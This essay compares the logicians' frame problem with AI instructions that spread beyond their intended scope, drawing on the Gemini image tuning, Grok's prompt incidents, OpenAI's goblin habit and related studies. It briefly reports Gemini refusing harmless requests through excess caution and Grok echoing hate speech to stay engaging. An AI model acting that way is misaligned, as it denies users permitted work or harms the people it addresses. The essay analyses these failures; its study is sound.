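# The Frame Problem and Why Narrow Instructions to AI Models Spread Too Far

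## The frame problem and the scope of an instruction

The frame problem in artificial intelligence is how to describe an action in logic and convey everything it leaves unchanged, when there is far too much to list. John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes set the problem out in 1969, and logicians have since more or less solved it. People who give instructions to today's AI models run into a problem that looks similar. Suppose a company tells its image model to show a diverse range of people, so that a request for a doctor doesn't always produce the same sort of doctor. A user then asks for the delegates who signed the US Constitution in 1787, and the model shows a diverse range of people even though the historical record establishes who the delegates were. Google's Gemini app had a failure of this sort in early 2024. Raghavan (2024) wrote in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*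 that the company's tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range".

Both cases involve a short statement about what should change that leaves everything else unspecified. It is an open question whether the similarity goes any deeper. The logicians wrote about robots and blocks, so applying their ideas to instructions is an interpretation, and it could explain very little.

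### Moving a block without repainting it

Two red blocks, A and B, are on a table. A robot moves A to the other end. What color is B?

B is obviously still red, but that doesn't follow if the robot's whole description of moving is "after you move a block to a place, the block is at that place". Nothing in that description rules out that moving A repaints B, or even A itself. The crude fix is to add a statement that moving a block changes no colors, another that painting a block changes no positions, and so on for nearly every pairing of an action with a property. In *The Frame Problem Today*, McCarthy (1987) estimated that a general store of common sense with m kinds of action and n properties would need about m times n such statements. A hundred actions and five hundred properties would need close to 50,000, almost all of them too dull for anyone to say aloud. McCarthy reasoned that since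 people describe actions to each other all the time without including these facts, it must be possible to do without them. He also wondered whether "persistence problem" would have been a better name.

People seem to rely on inertia, the default assumption that things stay as they were unless someone says they have changed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* describes the technical problem as formalizing that default. This is hard because the default has an open-ended set of exceptions. For example, moving a block into a pot of paint does change its color. Classical logic cannot express a rule that later exceptions may overturn, so logicians needed special axioms or new logics.

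The related qualification problem is that it is impossible to list every condition under which a rule or action fails to apply as intended. Turning the key starts the car, unless the tank is empty, the battery is disconnected or there is a potato in the tailpipe. The potato example is McCarthy's, and Ginsberg and Smith repeat it in *Reasoning About Action II*.

The ramification problem is how to represent the indirect effects of an action. In *Challenges for Action Theories*, Thielscher gives an example in which flipping a light switch sets off a chain of events: the room goes dark, a person runs into a chair, a television implodes, and a fire alarm goes off.

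The frame problem and the problem of indirect effects interfere with each other. If a reasoner applies too strongly the default of inertia, that things stay as they are, it will conclude that your shirt is still in the hallway after you walk into a room. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic-Based Artificial Intelligence* gives this example and makes the general point that indirect effects have to override the default, or the answers will be wrong.

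### How an instruction reaches a model

For this comparison, a behavioral instruction is any attempt to change how a model behaves. It can reach the model by four routes, and many products use several at once.

- A prompt is text that the model reads together with the user's request. The user may write it, or the company may put it there in advance.
- A stored preference is a note about the user that an assistant keeps from earlier conversations and supplies to the model again later, such as "drinks only hand-poured single-origin coffee".
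- Training examples are requests paired with the answers that developers want. Further training of an already trained model on a smaller set like this goes by the name fine-tuning. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that a model fresh from its initial training may not follow instructions at all, because nobody has trained it to.
- A reward is a score. People, or another program, rate the model's answers, and training makes the highly rated kind more likely.

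Prompts and stored preferences don't change the model, so their influence ends when the text is deleted. Training examples and rewards do change it, and that change carries over to every later request, including ones nobody had in mind. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of ways to teach models through feedback in words, makes the same distinction. It also orders the training methods by how much of the original feedback they keep, from those that train on the full written critique to those that reduce a judgment to a single number.

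That compression probably matters a good deal here, because a reward of 0.9 can't include a condition like "only when you write to my boss", as a sentence can. Trainers can give the reward only in the right situations, but the model then has to infer the restriction from the pattern of scores. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* describes a case where this went wrong. While training an optional "Nerdy" personality, the company unknowingly gave especially high rewards to metaphors about creatures, and in early testing GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins unusually often in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool.

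The scope of an instruction is the set of situations in which the person giving it wants behavior to change. Over-application means following the instruction outside that set. In *RLVF*, Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues (2024) give the example of an instruction to answer specific Python coding questions with a code snippet and no explanation. A request to write a basic queue class in Python is in scope, while a question about when the Haitian revolution began is out of scope. They call the harder cases between these near-scope. For example, "What good C++ libraries are there for trees?" concerns programming and shares vocabulary with the instruction, but still deserves an ordinary answer.

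They found that models given such feedback in the prompt applied it where it was irrelevant. They argue that ordinary training on examples doesn't constrain behavior elsewhere either. Someone who asks for more detail in personal emails may start getting wordier work emails.

An instruction's scope depends on what the person wants, and the wording may capture this well, badly or not at all. "Show a diverse range of people," for example, states no limit. Stored preferences are especially prone to leaving out their limits, since people state them once, in general terms, and the assistant brings them back months later in circumstances nobody pictured. *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) tests how models handle this with 1,227 pairs of situations. The user's preference and request stay the same within each pair, and the preference remains true of the user, but the circumstances differ so that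 the preference should guide the answer in only one situation. When eight recent models wrote their own answers, they used the preference in both situations in 71 to 92 percent of the scored pairs.

In one of the pairs, the coffee drinker from the list above is at a market counter and pays for drinks with credit on a wristband. In one version the wristband has plenty of credit, and the right advice is to get the pour-over. In the other it has only enough for the self-serve urn. Claude Opus 5's answer to that second version began "Skip the urn" and recommended putting off coffee until the user could visit another shop.

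### Three ways of going too far

In terms of the frame problem, the instruction in cases like these is the action, and the model's ways of answering different kinds of request are the properties of the blocks. An instruction about emails to the boss should change those emails and leave the rest of the model's behavior as it was, just as the action leaves block B's color unchanged.

Take another example from Stephan and colleagues, "Don't use emojis when drafting emails to my boss", and imagine it going wrong.

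The boss writes to ask which emoji the team wants as its symbol in the office chat. The model drafts a reply that describes the emoji at length in words but never shows it. The instruction's wording covers this reply because it is an email to the boss, but the user would have made an exception if they had thought of the case. This is a qualification failure, meaning that the exceptions were missing from the start. The coffee drinker's preference and the instruction to show a range of people seem to be cases of the same kind.

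Now suppose the model also drops emojis from the user's messages to friends. The user did nothing wrong, because the instruction named the boss, and the model changed behavior that should have stayed the same. This is the frame problem proper, or the closest an instruction gets to it. Adding a list of exceptions would be a strange response because the instruction was already limited to the boss.

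In a ramification failure, an instruction changes an underlying trait, and that trait changes other behavior that nobody asked to change. For example, a model learning to leave out emojis becomes more formal in general. It then stops making jokes, its greetings become stiff, and it writes a birthday message to the user's sister in the style of a business letter.

The comparison fits fine-tuning imperfectly. The frame problem concerns a gap in a description. Block B stays red however badly the logician describes the move, and the worst result is a reasoner that fails to reach a true conclusion or reaches a false one. But when training on one kind of request shifts a model's answers to another kind, the model itself has changed, as if moving A did splash paint on B. Prompts and stored preferences are closer to the original problem, because the model reads a short statement and has to work out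 what the statement leaves alone, which is roughly the position of McCarthy's reasoner. So the comparison may fit instructions given in words better than it fits fine-tuning, though this is still a guess that evidence could count against.

Wu and Liu (2025), in *ProRAC*, asked language models about the state of a small world after a series of actions, such as where each crate is once a truck has driven off. They report that the models' errors relate closely to the frame, ramification and qualification problems. Their method has the model carry out one action at a time and write out the state of every object after each step, including the objects that nothing touched. This raised the score of GPT-4o, by now an old model, from between 89 and 97 percent to 100 percent on three kinds of question about stacked blocks. The method requires spelling out all the unchanged facts that McCarthy wanted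 to avoid stating. These results don't automatically carry over to a model that drops emojis from messages to friends, because that model has changed its own conduct rather than made a mistake about a world it was asked to describe.

### What the comparison has to achieve

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some philosophers have construed the frame problem so broadly that it becomes indistinguishable from the general problem of formalizing common sense, and is no longer tied to the logical problems that researchers actually found. This broad reading goes back to Daniel Dennett and Jerry Fodor, and it has defenders. Applied to AI models, a broad enough reading would cover every case in which a model does something its user didn't want. To be useful, the comparison with AI models should do three things.

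Different kinds of failure should be distinguished, but this is harder than the emoji examples suggest, and the logicians had the same trouble. Ginsberg and Smith consider a robot that tries to move a block to a spot occupied by another block. The obstacle may stop the move, which makes it a qualification. Or a strong enough arm may knock the obstacle aside, which makes its new position a ramification. The rule that two things can't occupy the same place is consistent with both outcomes, so predicting which will happen requires more information about the arm. Similarly, a stiff message to a friend could result from applying the emoji rule outside its scope or from a general shift toward formality. The message alone isn't enough to tell which, so someone would have to check whether other signs of formality also changed, including ones unrelated to emojis.

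In the version of the market counter example with too little credit, Claude Opus 5 correctly picked the cheap drip coffee when the researchers gave it four ready-made replies to choose from. It went wrong only when it wrote the answer itself. The correct choice is hard to explain if the only problem was that nobody had listed the exception, so the qualification label is either wrong for this case or covers only part of it.

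The comparison should also predict in advance which contexts are affected. Inertia alone doesn't help, because assuming that things stay the same doesn't indicate where that assumption will fail. The three failure types help a little more. A qualification failure should appear in requests that match the instruction's wording but that its author never pictured. If persistence has failed, the change should also appear in requests that the wording clearly excludes. A ramification failure should produce a cluster of changes that all depend on the same underlying trait, and the cluster may be far from the original topic. These predictions are rough and overlap in places, but they are falsifiable.

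Each kind of failure calls for a different remedy. Missing exceptions can be stated, or the instruction can be framed as a default that circumstances can override. Failed persistence calls for something that actively holds behavior in place outside the instruction's scope. Stephan and colleagues developed a training method that does this. It rewards the model for following feedback on in-scope prompts and trains it to keep its original answers on near-scope and out-of-scope ones, which cut overgeneralization by 30 percent. The method looks a lot like inertia written into the training objective. However, their reasoning starts from preference training and shows no visible influence from the logicians, so the result fits the comparison with the frame problem without showing that the comparison was needed to find the remedy. For a ramification failure, a list of exceptions should be nearly useless,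 and the shared trait would need to be fixed instead.

The frame problem has to explain over-applied preferences better than simpler accounts do. *OP-Bench* (2026), a test of assistants that overuse what they remember about a user, found that models gave more attention (the weight a model places on each piece of text as it computes its answer) to retrieved memories than to the user's actual question, even after a correction for length. If that accounts for most over-applied preferences, the practical advice is to retrieve less and weight it lower, and McCarthy's frame problem isn't needed to explain them. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) offers a more general explanation. It treats the gap between what developers want and the measurable stand-in they train on as a problem of generalization, or how a system that learned from some cases behaves on others. It proposes checking models against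 stand-ins held back from training as well as against new examples. Most people who watch a model put its user's coffee preference ahead of the user's budget would already say that it overgeneralized. If that description predicts the failure in the same contexts and suggests the same repairs, then the terms "frame", "qualification" and "ramification" only redescribe it.

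## Reports from deployed systems

Google, xAI and OpenAI have each published an explanation of a case in which one of their products applied a behavior well beyond where it belonged. Developers gave the instructions in these cases for their own purposes, not to test a theory about scope. The evidence is limited because the companies were describing their own mistakes and chose what to disclose. The public heard about each case because it was embarrassing or funny, and instructions that stay within their scope don't make the news, so nobody can tell from these cases how often instructions spread. Most of the cases also lack a comparison with the same system without the instruction. OpenAI's audit of its goblins comes closest to having one.

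None of the three companies used the logicians' terms, and they sometimes disclosed too little to tell whether a case is a failure of qualification, persistence or ramification.

### Gemini's pictures of people

Google's Gemini app began generating pictures of people at the start of February 2024, using the Imagen 2 image model. Raghavan, a senior vice president, wrote that the company had tuned the feature to avoid problems with earlier image generators, such as violent or sexually explicit pictures. Google also wanted it to work for users all over the world. Someone who asks for football players or a person walking a dog may well want to see a range of people, but a request for "a white veterinarian with a dog", or for people in a particular historical setting, should produce what the user asked for.

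The Washington Post (2024) described a viral post in which a request to Google's Gemini for a portrait of an American Founding Father produced a Native American man in a headdress, a Black man, an Asian man and another darker-skinned man, all in colonial clothes. A request for a pope produced an Indian woman and a Black man. On February 22, Google stopped Gemini from making pictures of people.

Raghavan said the tuning did not account for cases where the model should not show a range of people. He said the model also became far more cautious over time than Google intended, refusing harmless requests because it treated them as sensitive.

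The missing allowance looks like a qualification failure. "Show a range of people" covers a request for a Founding Father as fully as a request for a dog walker, and Google hadn't provided for the difference. Jack Krawczyk, who led the product, proposed the obvious repair. He said Google would keep the behavior for open-ended prompts and tune it further for historical contexts, which "have more nuance to them" (Morris, 2024, *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch*). But an exception for history needs exceptions of its own, and a model can't apply "be historically accurate" without knowing a good deal about each case. The Post pointed out that archaeologists have evidence of Black people living in Viking-era Britain, and that several of the cardinals then considered likely to become pope were Black men from African countries.

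The excess caution is harder to classify. Google wanted the model to produce fewer pictures of a few kinds, but the model refused more in general. This would be a ramification if the tuning had raised some overall level of caution. That explanation is little more than a guess, because Raghavan gave no examples of the refused prompts and didn't explain why the caution grew.

Google confirmed that it tuned the feature, but not the more popular explanation that software silently rewrote users' prompts. *Google hits pause on Gemini's people pictures*, from the technology newsletter Platformer, stated the rewriting as fact and blamed the refusals on it too. A press report in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, was more careful. Its reporters wrote that Gemini "seems to" insert terms such as "South Asian" or "non-binary" before a prompt reaches the image model. They relied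 on an X user who claimed to have talked Gemini into describing the system, and on what they knew of similar products.

Margaret Mitchell, a former co-lead of Google's Ethical AI team, suggested two possible mechanisms to the Post. Software might add terms to the prompt, perhaps at random, so that "portrait of a chef" becomes "portrait of a chef who is Indigenous". Or Gemini might make ten pictures, rank those with darker-skinned people higher and show the top four. Google declined to answer the newspaper's questions.

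The mechanism matters a lot for the comparison with the frame problem. If software added the words, the image model followed its prompt, and the mistake was in a program that may not have checked what the request was about. If software reordered the finished pictures, the image model's behavior didn't change. Neither case involves anything like McCarthy's reasoner, so the best-known example of an over-applied instruction may not involve a model misjudging an instruction. Controlled tests of diversity prompts avoid this doubt because the experimenters know what they told the model.

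OpenAI had used a comparable technique in July 2022 on DALL-E, its image generator. According to the Post, the change applied only when a user asked for a person without specifying race or gender. That condition would leave a request for a white veterinarian unchanged, but a request for a Founding Father would still trigger the change because it doesn't specify a race.

It's also unclear how often Gemini went wrong. Before the shutdown, a Post reporter tried six requests that named no race, among them an engineer, a teacher and a gay couple, and got white people. Google wanted Gemini to show a range of people for open-ended requests like these. Six prompts from one reporter can't establish much, but the tuning may also have failed on the requests it was meant for.

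Google began restoring the ability to generate pictures of people about six months later, in August 2024, with a newer model called Imagen 3. Google's *New in Gemini* announced early access for paying users, in English first. The company mentioned technical improvements, better evaluation sets and red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to provoke failures. It did not explain what happened to the original tuning, so the repair doesn't show whether adding exceptions was enough.

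### Grok and South Africa

Grok is a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI that answers people who mention it in posts on X. For several hours on May 14, 2025, it kept bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa. In an exchange that Fortune (2025) reproduced, a user asked how many times HBO had changed its name. Grok answered that it had done so twice since 2020, then added a paragraph about South Africa with no transition. It responded similarly to questions about a baseball player's salary and cuts to Medicaid.

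Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* quotes xAI's statement from the following day, which said that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the bot's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time. The change "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic". The company didn't identify the person. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) quotes xAI as saying that the change had bypassed its usual review. xAI promised extra checks and a round-the-clock monitoring team, and IT-Online reported that the company began publishing Grok's prompts.

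If the added text was an instruction for answering questions about South Africa, this is the clearest example so far of the frame problem proper, because an instruction about one topic should have left answers about baseball unchanged. But the text may have been an instruction to bring up South Africa whatever the question was, in which case Grok followed it and nothing spread. The phrase "on a political topic" favors the first reading only slightly. Grok produced a supposed copy of the change for the social scientist Zeynep Tufekci, but as Platformer warned, chatbots make such things up.

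The replies alone wouldn't even show that a prompt was responsible. In 2024 Anthropic located the internal features that represent the Golden Gate Bridge in its chatbot Claude and built a version with those features turned up. When asked how to spend $10, this version recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll, although nobody had given it an instruction about bridges. Two computer scientists told the news site 404 Media that the suddenness of the change in Grok pointed to the prompt, and xAI then confirmed it.

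Grok misbehaved again on July 8, 2025, and the explanation was more specific this time. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) quoted it on his blog from Grok's X account. The company had run ablations, removing parts of the prompt to see what changed, and had traced the problem to three instructions: not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct, to understand the tone, context and language of a post and "reflect that in your response", and to write engaging replies that sounded human. With these instructions, Grok reinforced whatever views it found in a thread, including hate speech.

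The line about tone seems to be a straightforward qualification failure. A hateful thread has a tone too, so the wording covers it, but anyone asked about that case beforehand would presumably have made an exception. The line about engaging replies may have had a less direct effect, since the explanation describes Grok setting aside its "core values" to hold a user's interest, which would make it closer to a ramification. Ablation is a control of sorts, because it compares the same bot with and without a given line, but the explanation gives no counts or examples of what each line did separately.

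### How the goblins spread

After OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that it was overfamiliar, and the company began checking for verbal tics. A safety researcher had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" in a few responses and asked for both words to be included in the check. This was how OpenAI first noticed that, since the launch, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 percent and "gremlin" by 52 percent. The increases didn't seem alarming at the time because both words were still rare.

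With GPT-5.4 the creatures became more noticeable, and OpenAI found that they were concentrated among users who had picked the "Nerdy" personality. That personality accounted for 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 percent of its mentions of goblins, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of the traffic. Its prompt asked for an "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor". The parts OpenAI published ask for playful language but don't mention any creatures.

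The company then examined the rewards it had used in training by comparing their scores for answers that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with their scores for answers to the same task that didn't. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score the answers with those words higher, and it did so in 76.2 percent of the datasets in the audit. Comparing answers to the same task rules out the possibility that goblins scored well only because they turn up in requests for fantasy stories. It doesn't show whether the reward favored the words themselves, because playful answers may contain more goblins and the reward may have been responding to the playfulness.

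None of this explained the goblins outside the Nerdy personality, because OpenAI had applied the reward only to that personality. So it tracked mentions during training, with and without the Nerdy prompt, and found that they rose by nearly the same proportion. The habit could therefore spread beyond the Nerdy personality and still be concentrated there. To use invented figures, mentions might go from 10 to 30 per thousand answers with the prompt and from 0.1 to 0.3 without it. Both rates have tripled, but goblins are still 100 times as common in Nerdy answers.

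OpenAI also described a feedback loop. Some of the playful answers that earned high rewards contained creatures, so the model mentioned creatures more often. The company used its models' answers as examples in later fine-tuning, which strengthened the habit. When staff searched GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data, they found many goblins and gremlins, and also raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

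OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and GPT-5.4 mentioned creatures less often afterward. OpenAI also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 was already in training by then. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 did.

The spread from Nerdy answers to others is provisionally a failure of persistence, because OpenAI rewarded a behavior under one prompt and it changed under the others too. It could also be a ramification, since training may have made the model more whimsical in general, with goblins as one symptom. The variety of creatures and the complaints about overfamiliarity hint at this, but OpenAI published figures only for goblins and gremlins. Counts of jokes or pet names in ordinary answers would help decide between the two. The feedback loop doesn't fit any of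 the three types, because the results of one round of training became the instructions for another. In the blocks example, moving block A to the other end of the table doesn't change the description of the next move.

OpenAI did not report retraining the same model without the Nerdy reward, which would be the most direct test. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, ran a small imitation on open models. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on answers that mentioned goblins, using the same system prompt (the standing text ahead of the user's request) throughout each run, and then tested it with other prompts. After training with "You are a helpful assistant", the model mentioned goblins in 56 percent of answers under that prompt and in 39 percent under the others, which included OpenAI's own ban on creatures. After training with prompts that set up a distinct character, the figures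 were 63.8 percent and 0.4 percent.

Zhao and colleagues attribute the difference to a default persona that influences the model's behavior under every prompt. The effects of training spread when it changes this persona, but mostly stay within the trained character when that character is far from the default.

One of their distinct characters was the opening sentence of the Nerdy prompt, and a model trained to mention goblins under it mentioned them almost only under it. This complicates a simple reading of the OpenAI case, but the two results needn't conflict, since their experiment used example answers where OpenAI used rewards, and their models were far smaller. Another of their experiments suggests a way to reconcile the results. They first trained the model to mention goblins with no system prompt, which produced goblins in 46 percent of answers under other prompts. Training it again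 in character raised the figure to 68 percent. Once a habit is part of a model's default behavior, further training in a narrow setting seems to strengthen it everywhere. OpenAI's reuse of old answers could have made goblins part of its model's default behavior, in which case that reuse may have spread them more than the reward did.

### A ban with one exception

As a stopgap for GPT-5.5, OpenAI added another instruction to the standing prompt of Codex. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes the instruction, which forbids talk of goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons and every other kind of creature unless the mention is "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to what the user asked. OpenAI had posted the text on GitHub, where anyone could read it, as Gizmodo's *'Never Talk About Goblins'* noted.

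This ban is much wider than the fault it was meant to correct, since the model had no known problem with horses, for example. The final clause is supposed to make up for that by having the model decide each time whether a creature is relevant, rather than listing permitted cases such as a database for a zoo or a bug in a game about trolls. Google's tuning could have used a similar clause, perhaps "unless the context settles who these people were". The clause is short because it leaves the model to judge relevance, and it works only as well as the model does so.

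A little evidence about the habit and the ban comes from outside OpenAI. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, a post written before OpenAI published its findings, quotes Arena, a site where people compare models, which confirmed the pattern in its own traffic, where no ban was in force. The post also describes about an hour of trying to draw goblins out of five GPT models with single questions, which mostly failed. When asked ten times for a creature beginning with G, GPT-5.5 answered "giraffe" every time. Across 50 replies about fantasy and adventure, goblins came up twice. The post treats these results as evidence against a training artifact, but OpenAI's audit soon pointed to one. The models' habit was to use goblins as metaphors, and a question asking for an animal's name gives them little occasion to do so. A test of whether an instruction has spread can therefore miss the spread by looking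 in the wrong contexts, even ones where goblins are a natural subject, such as fantasy.

The same author asked the models to say in one word whether goblins are good or bad. Without a system prompt, GPT-5.5 answered "bad" ten times out of ten. With the Codex prompt, which contains the ban, it answered "good" ten times out of ten, and GPT-5.4 went from two "good" answers to ten. The Codex prompt contains much more than the ban, so some other part of it may have caused the change.

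## How logicians solved the frame problem

In a world of blocks, the logicians could name every action and every property in advance, an advantage that anyone trying to explain the goblins lacks. Even so, they took from 1969 to 1991 to reach the solution that is now standard, and the best-known attempt in between failed on a story with three steps. The standard solution keeps unlisted things the same with little effort, but somebody must first write a correct list of what changes and when, because no logic supplies one.

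### Counting the axioms

The logicians worked in a language called the situation calculus, described in Brachman and Levesque's lecture slides, *Actions* (2005). An action is something like dropping a vase, and a situation is a history of actions. S0 is the starting situation, before any action, and do(a, s) is the situation that results from doing action a in situation s. A fluent is a property whose value can differ between situations, such as whether the vase is broken. The formula `Broken(vase, do(drop(vase), S0))`, which omits who drops the vase, means that the vase is broken after someone drops it in the starting situation.

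An effect axiom describes what an action changes. For example, a fragile object breaks when someone drops it. A frame axiom describes what an action leaves unchanged, such as the object's color. Some frame axioms need extra conditions. For example, when someone drops something, an unbroken cup stays unbroken if the dropped object was not the cup or if the cup isn't fragile.

For A actions and F fluents, Brachman and Levesque put the number of frame axioms at about 2 × A × F, twice McCarthy's estimate, because a true fluent has to stay true and a false one has to stay false. A household robot with 10 actions and 20 fluents would need about 400. If each action affects two fluents, 20 effect axioms describe every change the robot can make, and the 400 frame axioms describe what its actions leave unchanged. An eleventh action would add about 40 more frame axioms. Their slides list using the phone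 and electing a new Prime Minister of Canada as examples of events that don't change an object's color.

Somebody has to think of the frame axioms, and a program has to reason with them quickly enough to be practical. For Brachman and Levesque, a solution would be a systematic procedure that generates all the frame axioms from the effect axioms, preferably in a compact form. Anyone adding an action to the description would then write down only its effects, and couldn't leave out a frame axiom by accident.

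### Minimizing abnormality

McCarthy proposed writing one rule, that things persist unless something is abnormal, and then assuming as little abnormality as the facts allow. He called the method circumscription. McCarthy (1985) illustrated it with birds in *Applications of Circumscription to Formalizing Common Sense Knowledge*. A bird can fly unless it is abnormal in a certain respect. Penguins are abnormal in that respect, so the rule doesn't apply to them. Another rule is that penguins can't fly unless they are abnormal in a different respect, which allows for a penguin that can. Each new exception is a separate axiom, so the original rule never has to list its exceptions.

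McCarthy had to divide abnormality into aspects, because if a penguin were simply abnormal, a reasoner could no longer assume that it has feathers. With aspects, the reasoner can treat a penguin as abnormal about flying and still assume it has feathers. An instruction to a model needs something similar, since an exception to one habit shouldn't suspend the others. But the person who writes the axioms decides where one aspect ends and the next begins.

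That person also has to decide what the minimizing may change. McCarthy pointed out that a reasoner free to reconsider which things are birds, penguins, ostriches and canaries can eliminate abnormality by concluding that there are no birds. He avoided this by holding some of the facts fixed. He proposed using a separate statement of policy to tell a program which facts to hold fixed, but admitted that he found this somewhat unsatisfactory.

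McCarthy listed seven uses for this kind of reasoning, and the one closest to giving instructions is its use as a convention between people talking to each other. Suppose a customer hires someone to build a bird cage, and the builder leaves off the top. The customer can refuse to pay, even though nobody mentioned that the bird could fly. If the cage was for a penguin, the customer should have said so. The convention would be valid even if most pet birds couldn't fly, because it determines who has to speak up and doesn't depend on what is likely.

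The instruction "Show a diverse range of people" would be harmless between two people who both assumed that it didn't apply to portraits of historical figures. A model may or may not have learned this convention from its training text, and we would need experiments to find out.

The method needs only one general rule for actions: a fact that is true before an event is still true afterward unless something about the event makes that fact abnormal. This rule replaces the robot's 400 frame axioms, provided that minimizing abnormality picks out the right exceptions.

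### The gun that unloads itself

It doesn't always do so. Hanks and McDermott (1986), in *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem*, tried the method on a short story that logicians now call the Yale shooting problem, after the authors' university. In the story, someone loads a gun, waits, and then shoots a person who was alive at the start.

Their description has four axioms. The first three are that the person is alive at the start, that the gun is loaded after anyone loads it, and that shooting with a loaded gun leaves the person dead and is abnormal with respect to the person's being alive. The fourth is the general rule of persistence. No axiom connects waiting with any change.

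Everyone expects the person to die. Minimizing abnormality, however, permits two histories.

| History | After loading | After waiting | After shooting | The one abnormality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | Alive, gun loaded | Alive, gun loaded | Dead, gun loaded | The person stops being alive at the shot |
| Unintended | Alive, gun loaded | Alive, gun unloaded | Alive, gun unloaded | The gun stops being loaded during the wait |

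The unintended history satisfies all the axioms. It is abnormal for the gun to become unloaded during the wait, but the shot is then harmless, and the person's survival is normal. Every history has at least one abnormality, because if the gun stays loaded and the person stays alive until the shot, the shot itself is abnormal. Circumscription prefers one history to another only when its abnormalities are a subset of the other's, and here neither set contains the other. A reasoner can therefore conclude only what is true in both the intended and unintended histories, which is that the person is alive until the shot and either alive or dead afterward.

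Hanks and McDermott traced the trouble to the order in which a reasoner makes its assumptions. If it begins at the start of the story and assumes at each step that things are normal, it concludes that the person dies. If it begins at the end, it assumes that the shot changed nothing and works backward to conclude that the gun must have been empty. Nothing in circumscription favors either order. Hanks and McDermott found the same two histories in a rival logic by Raymond Reiter and in one that McDermott had helped invent.

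As one repair, Yoav Shoham proposed preferring the histories in which abnormalities happen as late as possible. This preference selects the intended history, because the death at the shot comes later than the unloading during the wait. Vladimir Lifschitz worked out a version of circumscription that could express it. Hanks and McDermott argued that if people have to find a new ordering for each kind of problem and justify it separately, "the real theory of reasoning is the minimality criterion", and the logic is only a way to write it down. The preference for late changes also isn't always right. They noted that if several years passed before the shot, it would be reasonable to assume that the gun was no longer loaded.

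"Change as little as possible" therefore leaves a lot open, for instructions as well as for the gun example. Suppose a model asked for the delegates of 1787 has two defaults, to show a range of people and to show historical people as they were. It has to break one of them, and either choice makes one exception, so counting exceptions doesn't settle which. Hanks and McDermott discuss a similar case. Quakers are typically pacifists, Republicans typically aren't, and Richard Nixon was both. They didn't see the failure to settle whether he was a pacifist as a flaw in the logic, since it is hard to imagine what else it could have concluded. With the delegates, though, nearly everyone would agree that accuracy should win. Ranking the defaults would give that answer, but somebody has to supply the ranking, as Shoham supplied the direction of time.

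### Reiter's axiom

In 1991 Reiter published a solution that doesn't involve comparing histories. Brachman and Levesque derive it in a few steps.

The solution starts with all the effect axioms for a single fluent. In Brachman and Levesque's example, a thing breaks if it is fragile and someone drops it, or if a bomb explodes next to it. It stops being broken if someone repairs it. Logicians then assume that the list is complete, so nothing else breaks or mends anything. It follows that if a vase was whole before an action and broken after it, the action must have been dropping the vase or exploding a bomb beside it. Brachman and Levesque call statements of this form explanation closure axioms and observe that they are really frame axioms in disguise. The one about vases is equivalent to saying that a whole vase stays whole if nobody drops it and no bomb goes off beside it.

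The derivation also needs two smaller assumptions. No action may both break and mend the same thing at once, and actions with different names must be different actions. Everything about the fluent then fits into one successor state axiom:

```
F(do(a, s))  ↔  P(a, s)  ∨  ( F(s)  ∧  ¬N(a, s) )
```

P stands for the conditions under which action a makes F true, and N for the conditions under which it makes F false. In words, F holds after action a if and only if a makes F true, or F held before and a does not make it false. For broken things, this becomes:

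```
x is broken after action a if and only if
    a is dropping x, and x is fragile,
    or a is a bomb exploding next to x,
    or x was already broken, and a is not repairing x
```

The axiom applies to every action, so it covers the Canadian election without mentioning it. The household robot now needs 20 successor state axioms, one for each fluent, instead of 400 frame axioms. It also needs 10 axioms stating when each action is possible, and some to keep the names of actions distinct. The saving is real because the length of each successor state axiom is roughly proportional to the number of actions that affect its fluent, which is usually small.

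The same form disposes of the unloading gun. Hanks and McDermott's story contains no action that unloads it, so two short axioms are enough:

```
The gun is loaded after a if and only if
    a is loading, or the gun was already loaded

The person is alive after a if and only if
    the person was alive, and a is not shooting with a loaded gun
```

The gun is loaded after the first step, so it is still loaded after the wait. Firing it then kills the person. In the unintended history, the gun becomes unloaded with no cause, which contradicts the axiom about the gun.

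The reasoner uses ordinary logic throughout and never has to withdraw a conclusion. The risky step comes earlier, when whoever writes the axiom assumes that the causes they can think of are all the causes there are. If they forgot that heat can crack glass, the axiom implies that a vase in a furnace stays whole, with no sign in the logic that anything is wrong.

Reiter qualified his solution with the word "sometimes" in his paper's title. According to Brachman and Levesque, the solution depends on actions having deterministic effects and on relatively few actions affecting each fluent. Their basic version of the situation calculus also leaves out hidden events and simultaneous actions. *Monotonic Solution of the Frame Problem*, which also avoids conclusions that later facts can overturn, suggests that the approach may ultimately be limited by the lack of a uniform strategy for deciding which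 agents can affect which fluents. Whoever designs a blocks world can simply decide this, but someone would have to discover it for a model that answers questions about everything.

### Indirect effects and missing conditions

The completeness assumption can fail when effects have further effects. If a robot lifts block A off block B, then B becomes clear, meaning that nothing is on top of it. An author who thinks of lifting as something that happens to A could easily leave this out. The successor state axiom for "clear" then implies that B is still covered, while the general rule that a block is clear when nothing is on it implies that B is clear, so the description contradicts itself. To avoid this, the author first works out which indirect effects follow from the general rules, adds them to the list of causes, and only then assumes that the list is complete.

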